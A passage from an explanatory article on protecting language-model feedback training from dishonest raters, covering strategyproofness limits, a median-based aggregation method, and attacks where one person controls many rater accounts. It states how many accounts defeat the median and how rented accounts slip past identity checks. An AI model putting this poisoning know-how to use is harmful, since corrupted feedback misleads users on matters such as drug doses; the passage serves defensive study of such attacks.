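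Full protection is extremely expensive. The researchers measure success by the raters' average satisfaction with the finished model, and prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method must in some cases achieve no more than

$$\frac{1}{k}$$

of the best possible average. With ten raters, that is a tenth. More data doesn't help. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either let one fixed rater decide everything or choose between two options fixed in advance. If one rater decides and the other nine want the opposite, nine out of ten are dissatisfied. If the two fixed options are both bad, everyone is.

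The theorem describes the worst case, and a company can do much better by accepting a small incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating the weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer, then taking the median weight for each feature. Suppose four honest raters give a warning about side effects weights of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a saboteur reports −100. The average is −17.6, which would teach the model to avoid warnings, but the median is 3. The method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by choosing the model that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

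The researchers prove that the method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best result as raters and data increase, if the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. Real features are often connected. For example, adding a warning also makes an answer longer. The method also needs a lot of data from each rater. One term in its error grows with *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of raters and *n* is the number of comparisons from each, so doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons per rater to keep that term constant.

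Maximizing raters' average satisfaction is the right aim when they speak for the public, but a poor one for questions about drug doses, because most raters can be satisfied with a wrong answer. If people posing as pharmacists outnumbered the real ones, the median rating would reflect the impostors' opinion.

### When one person holds many accounts

These limits are meant to restrict people, but they apply to accounts. If 20 accounts share the questions about the rare drug, the cap limits each to 5 percent of the labels. One person who controls eight of them can still cast 40 percent of the votes and reduce support for the better answer to 48 percent. The median fails once that person controls ten of the 20 accounts.

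Dropping influential comparisons depends on the same count. A company that expects at most two saboteurs and allows each account 500 labels might set *K* at 1,000. Under the same rules, the project lead who told AlgorithmWatch's reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts could have supplied 20,000 labels from them, and the guarantee would not apply.

An identity check would stop one person from opening all these accounts in their own name, but it wouldn't stop a broker who rents accounts from real people. To apply a cap to the broker, the company has to link the rented accounts and count them as one rater.
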